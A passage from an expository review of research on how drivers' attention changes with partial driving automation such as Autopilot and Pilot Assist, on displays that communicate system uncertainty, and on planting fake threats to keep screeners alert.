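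Drivers had similar gaps in their understanding after a week of commuting on Autopilot. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla’s Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) lent a Model S to ten people in Iowa, who used Autopilot only on a divided highway. The participants had the manual and practised using the controls. Afterwards, only two of the nine people interviewed knew that the car could not respond to roundabouts, intersections and red lights. Four thought it could handle all three. Most participants had not encountered these situations with Autopilot on.

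Eight of the nine did know not to use the system on an icy road, mostly because they reasoned that the car couldn't detect the lane markings. So drivers can work out some limits without testing them, if they understand what the car depends on. This may be the safest form of exploration, but it doesn't help with failures whose cause the driver can't guess, such as the system suddenly failing to recognise a stationary queue.

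Drivers also learn the limits of the system that monitors their attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* followed 14 people for their first month with Autopilot. Over the weeks, the drivers responded faster to its attention reminders and learned when they could do something else between them.

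## What drivers did over weeks and months: field studies since 2020

People may not notice their attention slipping as they get used to a system, and some who do won't admit it to an interviewer. Several research groups have filmed drivers for weeks at a time instead of interviewing them, and counted how often they looked away, picked up a phone or let go of the wheel. The recordings can show whether attention fades as drivers get used to the system, as the exploration hypothesis predicts, or lasts as long as the system keeps failing.

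### A month with Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and MIT's AgeLab lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts for a month. Ten had a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also keeps the car centred in its lane. The original version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that people were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the start.

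The researchers then found errors in their coding of the Volvo video. They recoded all of it and dropped the Evoque drivers, whose video had not been checked the same way, so the result is now based on ten people. In the corrected data, those ten were more than three times as likely to be inattentive after a month, and IIHS also reports that they were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, counted drivers as inattentive when they handled electronics or drove with both hands off the wheel, neither of which directly shows where they were looking.

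Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, compared the same ten people with 19 others who drove the same two Volvos later, after software updates. Analysts reviewed the highway video second by second and marked any activity that needed the driver's eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on these activities.

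| Software (drivers) | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Total hours on Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 2.6 |
| After the first update (10) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| After both updates (9) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 25.9 |

In the first two weeks, the 20 people who drove before the second update were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it on. Automation may not explain all of the change, because people with the original software also became more distracted when driving by hand, perhaps as they got used to the car or forgot the cameras. But their distraction more than tripled with Pilot Assist on, compared with a rise of about 40 per cent when driving by hand.

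These percentages are shaky because they come from so few hours of driving (last column). The ten people with the original software used Pilot Assist for about 16 minutes each in the analysable video. After the first update, the 24.7 per cent in the last two weeks amounts to about nine minutes of activity among ten people, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like. One or two long meals could account for most of that. For the original software, the threefold rise in the odds of distraction was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval 0.96 to 11.2).

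The figure of 17 for hands-free driving is also doubtful. In the later analysis, the odds of driving hands-free with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17 times the odds when driving manually in those weeks, but only about 10 times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The correction notice may give the figure for the wrong comparison.

People who drove after both updates don't fit the pattern of a gradual decline, because they spent about a third of their Pilot Assist time on other activities from the beginning. They also used it far more than the other drivers. In the first two weeks they averaged two hours each, so within about two days they had as much practice as the others got in a month. If familiarity depends on hours of use, an attentive early phase could have ended too soon to show in a two-week average. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated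 with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that these people drove a lot on the kind of road where the system performs well.

But the researchers had also changed how they recruited and trained drivers. The last nine had to drive at least 100 miles of highway a week, and their training emphasised the benefits of Pilot Assist, while earlier drivers had heard more about its limits. Either change could have made the last nine more relaxed from the first day.

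### What new Autopilot users did about the reminders

The 14 new users in *Finding windows of opportunity* each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3, and together they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The car monitored their attention only by checking for a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a silent reminder, then added tones, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

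Drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, and 98 per cent of them ended at the silent stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that went past the silent stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. So drivers let the system prompt them more often, but usually responded before the reminders became unpleasant.

Drivers became quicker to respond by one measure but not by another. Silent reminders lasted about 0.4 seconds less in the fourth week than in the first. But in both weeks, drivers with both hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back. Many reminders appeared while the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and new users may have needed time to learn that holding it was not enough to end the reminder. If so, the reminders became shorter because drivers had learned how the sensor worked, not because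 they were more ready to drive.

Other behaviour around the reminders got worse. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of reminders in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. Drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder ended did so about a second sooner than they had at first. Around silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving.

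These shares cover only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side, so the researchers sampled moments when the driver was not steering, while the 2019 study sampled moments around a disengagement. Neither sample shows how attentive drivers were on an average mile. For about a third of the silent reminders, the analysts couldn't tell where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

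Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. The average lengths of the reminder stages before a lockout add up to about 25 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels nearly 800 metres. The driver was not necessarily looking away for all that time. Analysts could see the driver's hands in nine of the lockouts, eight of which began with a hand on the wheel, and they could read the driver's gaze in only five of the 16. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth.

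Still, a small study can easily miss the drivers who matter most, such as the one with 12 lockouts. If 1 driver in 14 behaves like this, a group of 21 drivers, one for each car in the 2019 study, has a 21 per cent chance of including none.

### Owners and newcomers

Most people keep a car for years, so even a month is a short test. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute report, compared people who owned cars with driver assistance to people who borrowed one for four weeks. There were 30 owners and 120 borrowers, according to a news item from the property-listing service NWMLS. Owners were nearly twice as likely to text, adjust the radio or do something else distracting with the systems on as with them off. Borrowers were more likely to stay attentive.

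According to Safe Car News, the Virginia Tech researchers suggest that drivers go through phases. In a novelty phase, drivers test the technology, don't quite trust it and stay involved in the driving. Later they trust it too much and take their eyes off the road. This is close to the exploration hypothesis, but adds that drivers eventually stop exploring.

But the owners and the borrowers were different people. The owners had chosen to buy the technology, and the borrowers may have driven more carefully simply because the cars weren't theirs. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) point out in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* that no single study has shown drivers passing from one phase to the next, and that earlier research, including Virginia Tech's, often mixed Level 1 and Level 2 cars.

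Cooper and colleagues followed commuters in five models of Level 2 car for six to eight weeks, and told them not to use the automation on one day a week. Those days were a better comparison than moments when drivers had chosen to switch the system off, because drivers preferred to take over when the road was demanding. With automation available, people listened to the radio more but were not otherwise noticeably more distracted, and they showed no more signs of fatigue. This conflicts with the Volvo results, possibly because the weekly instruction reminded drivers they were in an experiment. Like the Tesla drivers, though, these commuters triggered more warnings as the weeks went by, which the researchers interpret as a more relaxed way of using the system.

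A related experiment found that attention also depended on the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), the research arm of an American motoring association, reports that drivers may at first have paid more attention to the road with partial automation on than when driving by hand. After six weeks of practice, their attention under automation had fallen significantly, at least on the simpler road. This fits the imperfection hypothesis, because a system probably fails less often on a simple road, but a complex road also requires attention whether or not the car makes mistakes.

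Familiarity doesn't always make people less aware. InsideEVs describes an IIHS experiment that tested whether drivers had noticed a bear, an object nobody expects on a highway. Drivers familiar with Level 2 systems were the most aware of it when using one. Newcomers were the least aware with the system on, and in between with it off. Newcomers may watch the car's behavior so closely that they have little attention left for anything else. Exploring a system could therefore make drivers alert to it but slow to notice a hazard on the road.

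*Visual attention and steering wheel control* examined video of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, the share of glances downwards or to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18 per cent, and hands-free driving increased by 32 per cent. A vigilance decrement would develop over the course of the drive, so this immediate change looks more like a habit, or like drivers switching Autopilot on because they want to do something else.

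### Looking away without responding late

Most of these studies measured how often drivers were exposed to risk, while the 2019 study measured how they responded when a challenging situation arose. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), from the same MIT project, shows how both sets of results can be right. It presents a statistical model of where drivers looked just before and after they switched Autopilot off, based on 290 non-critical highway disengagements.

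Drivers looked at the road less before the disengagement than after it. With Autopilot on, 22 per cent of their glances down or at the centre of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4 per cent when they drove by hand, according to Cars.com's *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. That article misreports the 290 disengagements as 290 people. Drivers also did not make up for the longer glances away by looking at the road for longer in between, according to the abstract that Electrek quotes.

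Long glances away from the road matter because they leave less time to correct a failure. Suppose a car starts to drift, the driver has three seconds to correct it, and steering back takes one of them. A two-second glance leaves just enough time, even if the drift begins as the glance does. A five-second glance is too long if the drift begins during its first three seconds. But most of the time the car doesn't drift, so a driver can take thousands of long glances before one of them does any harm.

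Drivers also choose when to look away. If the 2019 drivers had been as busy as the Volvo drivers who had both updates, and hazards had come at random, the driver would have been eating, holding a phone or doing something similar in about 2,900 of the 8,729 tricky situations. The researchers recorded no late response in any of the 8,729. The 2019 drivers may have been more careful people, or the selection of cases may have hidden some lapses. But drivers probably also look up when they see roadworks or heavy traffic ahead. Reagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers tended to start distracting activities when they saw no immediate threat.

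This strategy works only for hazards that a driver can anticipate. The low miss probability in the 2019 data may therefore be accurate for such hazards but far too low for silent failures, which drivers are more likely to miss during the long glances that Morando and colleagues observed.

Disengagements are a poor guide to failures, because drivers often take over for other reasons. An MIT study of Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free highway system, found an average of 9.98 transfers of control per drive. Pnina Gershon, who led the study, had expected people to switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway. Drivers intervened because they preferred to drive, not because of danger, according to *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021). A driver who takes over that often stays in practice and has fewer long stretches in which to stop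 paying attention, however reliable the system is.

When a system switches itself off, it can distract the driver at a bad moment. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer examined such events among 14 people in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*. In the journal version (2023), they report that drivers took shorter looks at the road and kept switching between it and the instrument panel, probably to find out what had happened. So even when drivers notice a failure and react to it, some of the attention it attracts goes to the car instead of the traffic.

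### What the changes over time say about each hypothesis

Each group of Volvo drivers used one version of the software throughout, so software improvements can't explain why 20 of them became less attentive within a month. This counts against the imperfection hypothesis in its simplest form. Exploration explains the decline better, since drivers may have stopped watching closely once they felt they knew Pilot Assist.

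However, drivers new to the system may at first expect more failures than the car produces. In the learning rule used earlier, each trip moves the driver's expectation a tenth of the way towards the latest result, so ten trips close 65 per cent of the gap between the expected and true failure rates. The Volvo drivers typically made about ten highway trips in each half of the study. Their attention could therefore have fallen because they were learning the true failure rate, which is consistent with the imperfection hypothesis. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that attention keeps falling, or stays low, after expectations have settled.

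The Tesla owners come closest to providing that evidence. They were used to Autopilot, and the project that filmed them had recorded a tricky situation about every 13 miles, yet they took long glances away from the road. Frequent trouble was evidently not enough to keep them watching it. They might have looked away even more with a better system, so imperfection may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to explain the 2019 result by itself.

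The owners' answers don't entirely support exploration as the explanation either. *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports an early survey of 13 Tesla owners in the MIT project. Seven said they frequently used Autopilot in rain or snow, which the owner's manual warned could impair it. Only six had learned about Autopilot from the manual. Someone who often uses a system in the rain is no longer testing it there, so using Autopilot beyond its intended conditions can become as routine as using it within them.

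None of the field studies deliberately varied reliability, but the first Volvo update happened to change it. Before the update, Pilot Assist often stopped steering in tunnels, on sharp curves and where lane markings were poor, and a green steering-wheel symbol turned grey when it did. Afterwards, a researcher who knew the cars found that it steered almost continuously along a familiar 60-mile route. The drivers before and after the update had been recruited and trained in the same way, so comparing them is the closest thing to a test of the imperfection hypothesis on the road.

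Drivers with the better software were about 1.3 times as distracted in both halves of the month (7.4 against 5.7 per cent, then 24.7 against 18.8), as the imperfection hypothesis predicts. But other measures went the opposite way. In the last two weeks, people with the original software handled their phones for 6.3 per cent of their Pilot Assist time and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 per cent, while those with the better software did neither. With so few minutes of driving and different people in each group, chance could explain all of these differences. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the researchers couldn't be sure the differences came from the software.

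Even if the 1.3-fold rise in distraction were real, it would be small compared with the improvement in reliability. Suppose the update made failures ten times rarer and drivers' probability of missing a failure rose by the same factor as their distraction. Then k in the break-even condition would be about 0.1, and the less reliable system is safer only if k exceeds 1. Both assumptions are generous guesses. The update removed interruptions that the driver could see on the display, and nobody measured whether silent failures also became rarer.

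A better test would follow the same people through an update. The cars in the study of new Autopilot users ran 12 versions of Tesla's software during the project, but the researchers considered it beyond the project's scope to relate these changes to behaviour. The Volvo and Tesla studies both appeared in journals in 2025, but the Volvo drivers took part between 2016 and 2019, and the Tesla software dates from 2021 and 2022.

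Comparing different carmakers' systems can't replace such a test. Super Cruise watches the driver's eyes with a camera, while the Volvo and the Model 3 in these studies only sensed force on the steering wheel. A difference in attention between their drivers could come from the monitoring, the roads or the kind of person who buys each car, as well as from how often each system fails.

### Crashes and insurance claims

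More distraction need not lead to more crashes if the system compensates for it. IIHS noted in 2020 that adaptive cruise control might have safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and automatic braking, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown similar benefits from adding lane centring. Four years later, Reagan and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether partial automation makes people safer. They cite a Highway Loss Data Institute estimate that only about 4 per cent of registered vehicles in the United States had both adaptive cruise control and lane centring in 2022.

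Claims data are also poorly suited to this question. Insurers may know that a car has lane centring but usually don't know whether it was on during a crash. The Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for 23 per cent of their highway time, and highways account for about a third of the miles Americans drive. At that rate of use, the system would be on for roughly 8 per cent of all miles. Even if it halved the crash rate on those miles, the car's total crashes would fall by less than 4 per cent, because highway miles are safer than average. An effect that small would be hard to detect, whether it was a benefit or a harm.

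Researchers cannot realistically film enough drivers to compare crash rates. At one crash per 670,000 miles, they would need about 240 million miles with the system on, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference. The 14 Autopilot users drove 12,161 miles in total.

Researchers can instead count near-crashes, which are more common, but even these can be too rare. The Virginia Tech comparison recorded too few events related to drowsiness to support any conclusion, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary. A larger project, which the foundation describes in *Prevalence of Drowsy Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation*, uses recordings of more than 230 people in Level 2 cars. Virginia Tech plans to examine crashes and near-crashes, and whether drivers switch the system on because they are tired or about to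 do something distracting. If they do, some of the inattention that other studies attribute to automation began before the driver switched it on.

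## Telling the driver what the system cannot do

A driver can take thousands of long glances away from the road before one coincides with a failure, so experience is a poor guide to when it is safe to look away. The car could display how likely its software is to be wrong at each moment. Drivers could then look up when the risk was high, even in places where the car had never failed.

Lex Fridman made the fullest case for this approach in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018), a year before his MIT team reported on Autopilot drivers. He proposed seven principles for cars that share the driving with a person. Under one of them, "Imperfect by Design", engineers should focus more on communicating what the system perceives and where it falls short than on eliminating its shortcomings.

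### Fridman's principle and prototype

Fridman argues that engineers who aim for a perfect car have a reason to hide its flaws, because showing uncertainty looks wrong in a product that should have none. Drivers then have less information for deciding how far to trust the car. He calls this one of the greatest design failings of earlier semi-autonomous cars.

Fridman thinks a car that drives without a human needs "exceptional" perception, mapping and control. In a car that shares the driving with a human, these only need to be "good", because the software doesn't have to solve the hardest 1 per cent of cases. But the technology for sensing the driver and communicating with them must be exceptional. The choice between the two approaches, he argues, depends on whether it is easier to solve driving perfectly or to manage a person's trust and attention perfectly. He thinks managing the person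 is clearly easier.

But carmakers can also make a Level 2 car fail a tenth as often without making it drive perfectly, and the improved car can still display its uncertainty.

Fridman's team built a prototype that uses only cameras and relies mainly on machine learning. Thirty times a second, it estimates the driver's gaze, mental load and activity. It displays the lanes and objects it has recognised and how uncertain it is about them. It combines its estimates into one measure of risk, which rises if, for example, the driver keeps glancing at a phone. A synthetic voice tells the driver when the risk changes. A second neural network, trained on human steering, checks the main system.

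Fridman reports that showing drivers what the car detects around it worked better than warnings or ambiguous signals of uncertainty. But the paper describes no controlled safety test and gives no comparison group, takeover times or count of missed failures, so the claim is based on the developers' experience with their own car.

Another of his principles could work against this one. He wants each car to keep adapting to its driver, so that no two cars behave alike. But as a car adapts, the situations it handles badly may change, and a driver who had learned the old ones would depend more on the display to identify the new ones.

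### Failing often and reporting uncertainty

"Imperfect by Design" makes a different claim from the imperfection hypothesis, despite the similar name. How often a system fails doesn't determine whether it warns the driver. A car that fails once a year could still warn its driver whenever fog degrades its cameras, while another could fail every day without any warning, like the software in the 1990s flight simulation.

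The imperfection hypothesis requires drivers to experience failures, but under Fridman's principle they only need to see where failures are likely. If he is right, carmakers could improve their software without losing drivers' attention where it is needed. The display would teach every driver, without the near misses, what explorers learn by trial.

### What uncertainty displays did for drivers

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a driving simulator to test a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) describes the symbol as a schematic face with an uncertain expression. Only some participants had the symbol, but all of them drove with automation of both high and low reliability while doing other tasks.

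When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody brakes or steers) than drivers without it. They also understood the situation and the system's fallibility better, yet they trusted the system more.

Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, used seven bars on the instrument panel to show the system's level of uncertainty. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than those who did not, although they could spend longer looking away from the road, as Kunze and colleagues describe. They also trusted the automation less, according to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026).

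The symbol raised trust and the bars lowered it, but both seemed to help drivers respond. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a display works. It matters more whether trust rises and falls with what the car can do. Helldin's drivers also looked at the road less but responded sooner, probably because they used the bars to decide when to look. Relying on the bars this way is efficient if they change before every failure.

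In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) had 48 people drive a simulator with adaptive cruise control. Their first experiment compared separate warnings with continuous feedback on how close the system was to its operating limits. Drivers with continuous feedback more often acted before a failure developed, relied on the system more appropriately and understood it better. In a second experiment, a display that combined sound and images worked better than either alone.

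These drivers still had to steer, so they were probably more attentive than Level 2 drivers. Engineers can also calculate some of cruise control's limits, such as how hard it can brake. A display can show when the car is approaching such a limit, even if the software cannot detect whether it has missed an obstacle.

Kunze and colleagues measured the effects on attention in more detail. In their simulator, 34 people did a visual search task on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes. Visibility in the fog varied between about 90 metres and a kilometre. One group saw a stylised heartbeat that quickened from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened, while the other had no such display. At the end, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, and the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would have hit the vehicle.

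At their closest, the drivers with the heartbeat were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. They also swerved less sharply. Their first response was about a quarter of a second faster, but that difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have taken over better because they already knew more about the traffic around them.

As visibility went from good to poor, drivers who had the heartbeat also increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by about 22 percentage points and reduced their time on the tablet by as much. The other group's attention did not change significantly, even though they could see the fog if they looked up. Trust rose and fell with visibility only among drivers who had the heartbeat. The display also flashed red for half a second whenever the heartbeat quickened, which may account for some of the benefit.

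The failure happened when the displayed heartbeat was fastest, and a takeover request then alerted drivers to it. No driver faced a failure while the heartbeat was slow and reassuring. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of an accurate display without testing the harm of relying on a wrong one.

### Announced limits followed by silent failures

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulator studies with 45 people in total. Each person made five 25-minute drives through a city, with a day or two between drives. In the first study, the Level 2 car was highly reliable. In the second, it also had limits, which it announced with a message and a sound 4 seconds before switching itself off. Both studies also included staged silent failures.

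Nkusi and colleagues considered two opposite predictions. Announcing the system's limits might remind drivers that the car can't handle everything, so they watch more closely. Or drivers might assume that the car will announce every problem, and wait for the warning.

The results favoured the first prediction. Limits kept drivers' trust closer to the system's abilities, kept them monitoring it and helped them intervene better. But drivers still responded so badly to the silent failures that the researchers called their behaviour alarming, even though the car tracked their gaze and warned them when they looked away for more than 5 seconds.

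This is the best evidence so far that warnings don't necessarily make drivers careless about failures that come without warning. However, the car with limits also required the driver to act more often. Each limit was therefore a failure in the broad sense, so the imperfection hypothesis predicts the same result. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a car that reported its uncertainty without failing more often. The two studies also used different participants, who may have differed in how carefully they drove.

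### Showing what the car has detected

A symbol or a heartbeat warns drivers to be careful but doesn't show them what to look for. A car can instead display the objects it has detected, as Fridman recommended. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* describes an earlier study in which overlaying this information on the driver's view of the road improved awareness without changing trust or mental workload.

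*From Awareness to Intent*, the 2026 experiment with six silent failures per driver, tested this approach with 48 people. Some saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw a green line marking its planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, some saw both, and some saw neither. In a failure, the hazard had no box, or the planned path ran straight into it. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the path increased their trust the most. The statistical analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness.

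A missing box can reveal a failure that the software has not detected, which an uncertainty display cannot do. But the driver has to be looking ahead, see the pedestrian and notice that the box is missing, so it does little for someone looking at a phone. It also does little while a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked car, because there is nothing yet to put a box around. People who saw the planned path trusted the car more, which is not obviously good given how often it failed.

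*From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), another recent simulator study, compared a car that displayed nothing about its workings with two levels of visualisation. Its main result was also about trust. The more detailed visualisation significantly increased both people's trust in how the system functioned and how useful they found it. A carmaker may want that effect for its own sake, but a driver who trusts the car more could also watch it less, and a display makes driving safer only if drivers catch more failures.

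### What happens to the failures without a warning

An uncertainty display is useful only if the chance of failure it shows matches the real one. If it shows a 5 per cent chance of failure on 1,000 occasions, the car should fail on about 50 of them. The number also has to vary with the situation. If the display always showed the car's average failure rate, it would be accurate over a year, but the driver couldn't use it to decide when to look up.

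The hardest failures to report are those the software doesn't detect. Software that misses a trailer across the road may calculate a high probability that the road is clear. Even dirt or glare on a camera can trigger a warning only if the system detects it, and a US inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings is examining whether Tesla's system does.

Suppose that a car fails 100 times over some distance and a display warns the driver of 70 of these failures in advance. The other 30 come without warning. Without the display, drivers miss 20 per cent of both kinds of failure. With it, they miss 2 per cent of the failures it warns them about. The table shows the total number of missed failures for three levels of attention to the ones without a warning. All of these numbers are assumptions.

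| Drivers' behaviour | Missed, of 70 flagged | Missed, of 30 silent | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Display, but they watch as closely as before | 1.4 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Display, and they miss 40% of silent failures | 1.4 | 12 | 13.4 |
| Display, and they miss 80% of silent failures | 1.4 | 24 | 25.4 |

The display prevents almost two thirds of the missed failures if drivers keep watching as before. But if they look up only when it prompts them, they may miss more than 62 per cent of the 30 silent failures, and on these numbers they would then be safer without it.

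More generally, if a display flags a share s of failures and drivers catch every flagged one, they can afford to miss silent failures up to

1 / (1 − s)

times as often as before. With s = 0.7, that is 3.3 times. With s = 0.99, it is 100 times. A better display leaves more room for inattention, but it probably also causes more, because its silence is nearly always correct. For a driver who relies on it completely, a car with 100 failures, 70 of them flagged, is much like a silent car with 30 failures. The break-even condition then applies to those 30.

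Where drivers look offers some evidence of how they might behave. Helldin's drivers looked away for longer when they had the bars. In *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), people played Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car, which did not need them to watch. Those who received vibrations signalling different traffic situations answered more questions about the situation correctly than the others, but looked up less often. That is a good result at Level 4, but at Level 2 it would mean that drivers knew more about what the vibrations signalled and were less likely to see anything else. Nkusi and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since announcing the system's limits was associated with better monitoring.

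### False alarms and one more thing to watch

A display that warns at lower levels of uncertainty can flag more failures, but it will also warn more often when nothing goes wrong. *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, a simulator study with 34 volunteers, examined notifications for conditions in which the system performs below its best but can still drive. It describes the notification threshold as essentially a policy decision about the benefits and drawbacks of leaving the automation on.

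False warnings quickly outnumber real ones when failures are rare. Suppose the 100 failures happen over 100,000 miles, and the display also issues a false warning every 100 miles. It produces 1,000 false warnings and 70 real ones, so about 1 warning in 15 precedes a failure. If an update makes failures ten times rarer but leaves the false warnings unchanged, only 7 warnings are real, or about 1 in 144, and drivers have less reason to believe each one.

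A warning of a 7 per cent chance of failure is accurate if nothing happens 93 times out of 100, but drivers may learn from those 93 occasions to ignore it. Worse, they may still trust the absence of a warning, as drivers apparently did in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

The display also takes attention. Kunze and colleagues' participants spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at the heartbeat shortly before the takeover request. That is more than 7 seconds per minute, in which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 225 metres. Those participants also had a game-like search task on a tablet, so the heartbeat may have drawn their eyes from the tablet more than from the road. A Level 2 driver who is already watching the road would have to look away from it to see the display.

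Participants with the display reported significantly more effort than the group without it, and especially disliked having to keep checking it for changes. They also completed fewer search tasks, even when uncertainty was lowest. The researchers doubt that people would keep up the effort over longer use, especially with a car that performs safely. They cite earlier work in which people began to miss changes in an uncertainty display after watching it for a long time. The vigilance decrement can therefore also affect how well people monitor a display meant to compensate for it.

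Sound, vibration and graphics on the windscreen can reduce the need to look down, and Seppelt and Lee's results with a combined display support using more than one sense. But none of these solves the problem of false alarms.

### A car that warns against a more reliable car that doesn't

No experiment described here has shown that a car that communicates its limits is safer than a more reliable car that doesn't. Most of the experiments compared the same car with and without a display, or compared several displays. Their results support adding a good display, but they don't justify leaving the car's failures unfixed.

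Beller and colleagues came close to the right design, because they varied both reliability and the uncertainty symbol. Nkusi and colleagues compared a reliable car with one that had announced limits. But any improvement either team found in drivers' responses would have to be large to outweigh the less reliable car's additional failures.

Using the earlier example, suppose that a silent car fails 10 times over the distance in which the communicating car fails 100 times. If drivers of the silent car miss half of its failures, they miss 5. Drivers of the communicating car already miss 1.4 of the flagged failures, so they do better overall only if they miss fewer than 12 per cent of the unflagged ones. Even if drivers of the silent car missed all 10 of its failures, drivers of the communicating car would have to miss fewer than 29 per cent of the unflagged failures to do better. The miss rate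 for such failures in the test-track experiments was 28 per cent.

The carmaker could also put the display in the more reliable car. If it flagged the same 70 per cent of failures, only 3 of the 10 would be silent. Even if drivers missed all 3, they would miss about 3.1 failures in total. The less reliable car with a display could do better than that only if its drivers missed fewer than 6 per cent of its silent failures.

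To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign drivers to four groups. Two groups would have a car that fails often and two a car that fails rarely. In each pair, only one group's car would warn the driver when the system is uncertain. Everyone would drive the same roads for several weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off and for drivers to get used to the warnings, including the false ones.

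Late in the experiment, every driver would face the same silent failure at a place the car had always handled correctly. Drivers with a display would also face a flagged failure on another day. For each group, the researchers could then multiply the probability that drivers miss each kind of failure by how often the car produces it, add the results, and compare the groups' totals.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose drivers without a display miss 12 per cent of silent failures, and relying on the display raises that to 20 per cent. With one silent failure per driver, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 330 people in each group, or about 1,300 in all. Seppelt and Lee's experiment had 48 participants, as did the one comparing the boxes and the planned path.

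## Other ways to keep drivers attentive: planted failures, returned control and monitoring

A display can't warn drivers of a failure that the software doesn't detect, so they need some other reason to keep watching. If failures keep people alert, a carmaker could make real failures as rare as possible and add harmless fake ones. Airports already do something similar with the staff who X-ray luggage.

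### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airport screeners search for guns and bombs that almost never appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured how such rarity affects a search. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in images made to resemble X-rayed bags. They missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

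| Images with a target | Targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Targets became 50 times rarer, while the share that people missed grew by a factor of about 4.3. This puts k at about 0.37 in the break-even condition, so the total number of misses fell. Planting fake bombs could make an airport safer, because screeners get better at finding bombs when they are more common, and missing a fake one does no harm. More real bombs would also improve the screeners' detection rate, but they wouldn't make the airport safer.

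Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe how it works in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. If screeners don't report the weapon within a set time, a message tells them they missed a fake. They also get a message when they find a fake, and when they report a threat in a bag with no added image. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback that they would almost never get from real threats.

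The best evidence that extra targets help comes from the laboratory. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to miss fewer rare targets, and most failed. The successful method interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. The benefit lasted into the periods between bursts, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants had similarly stayed alert after the automation had performed badly for a while.

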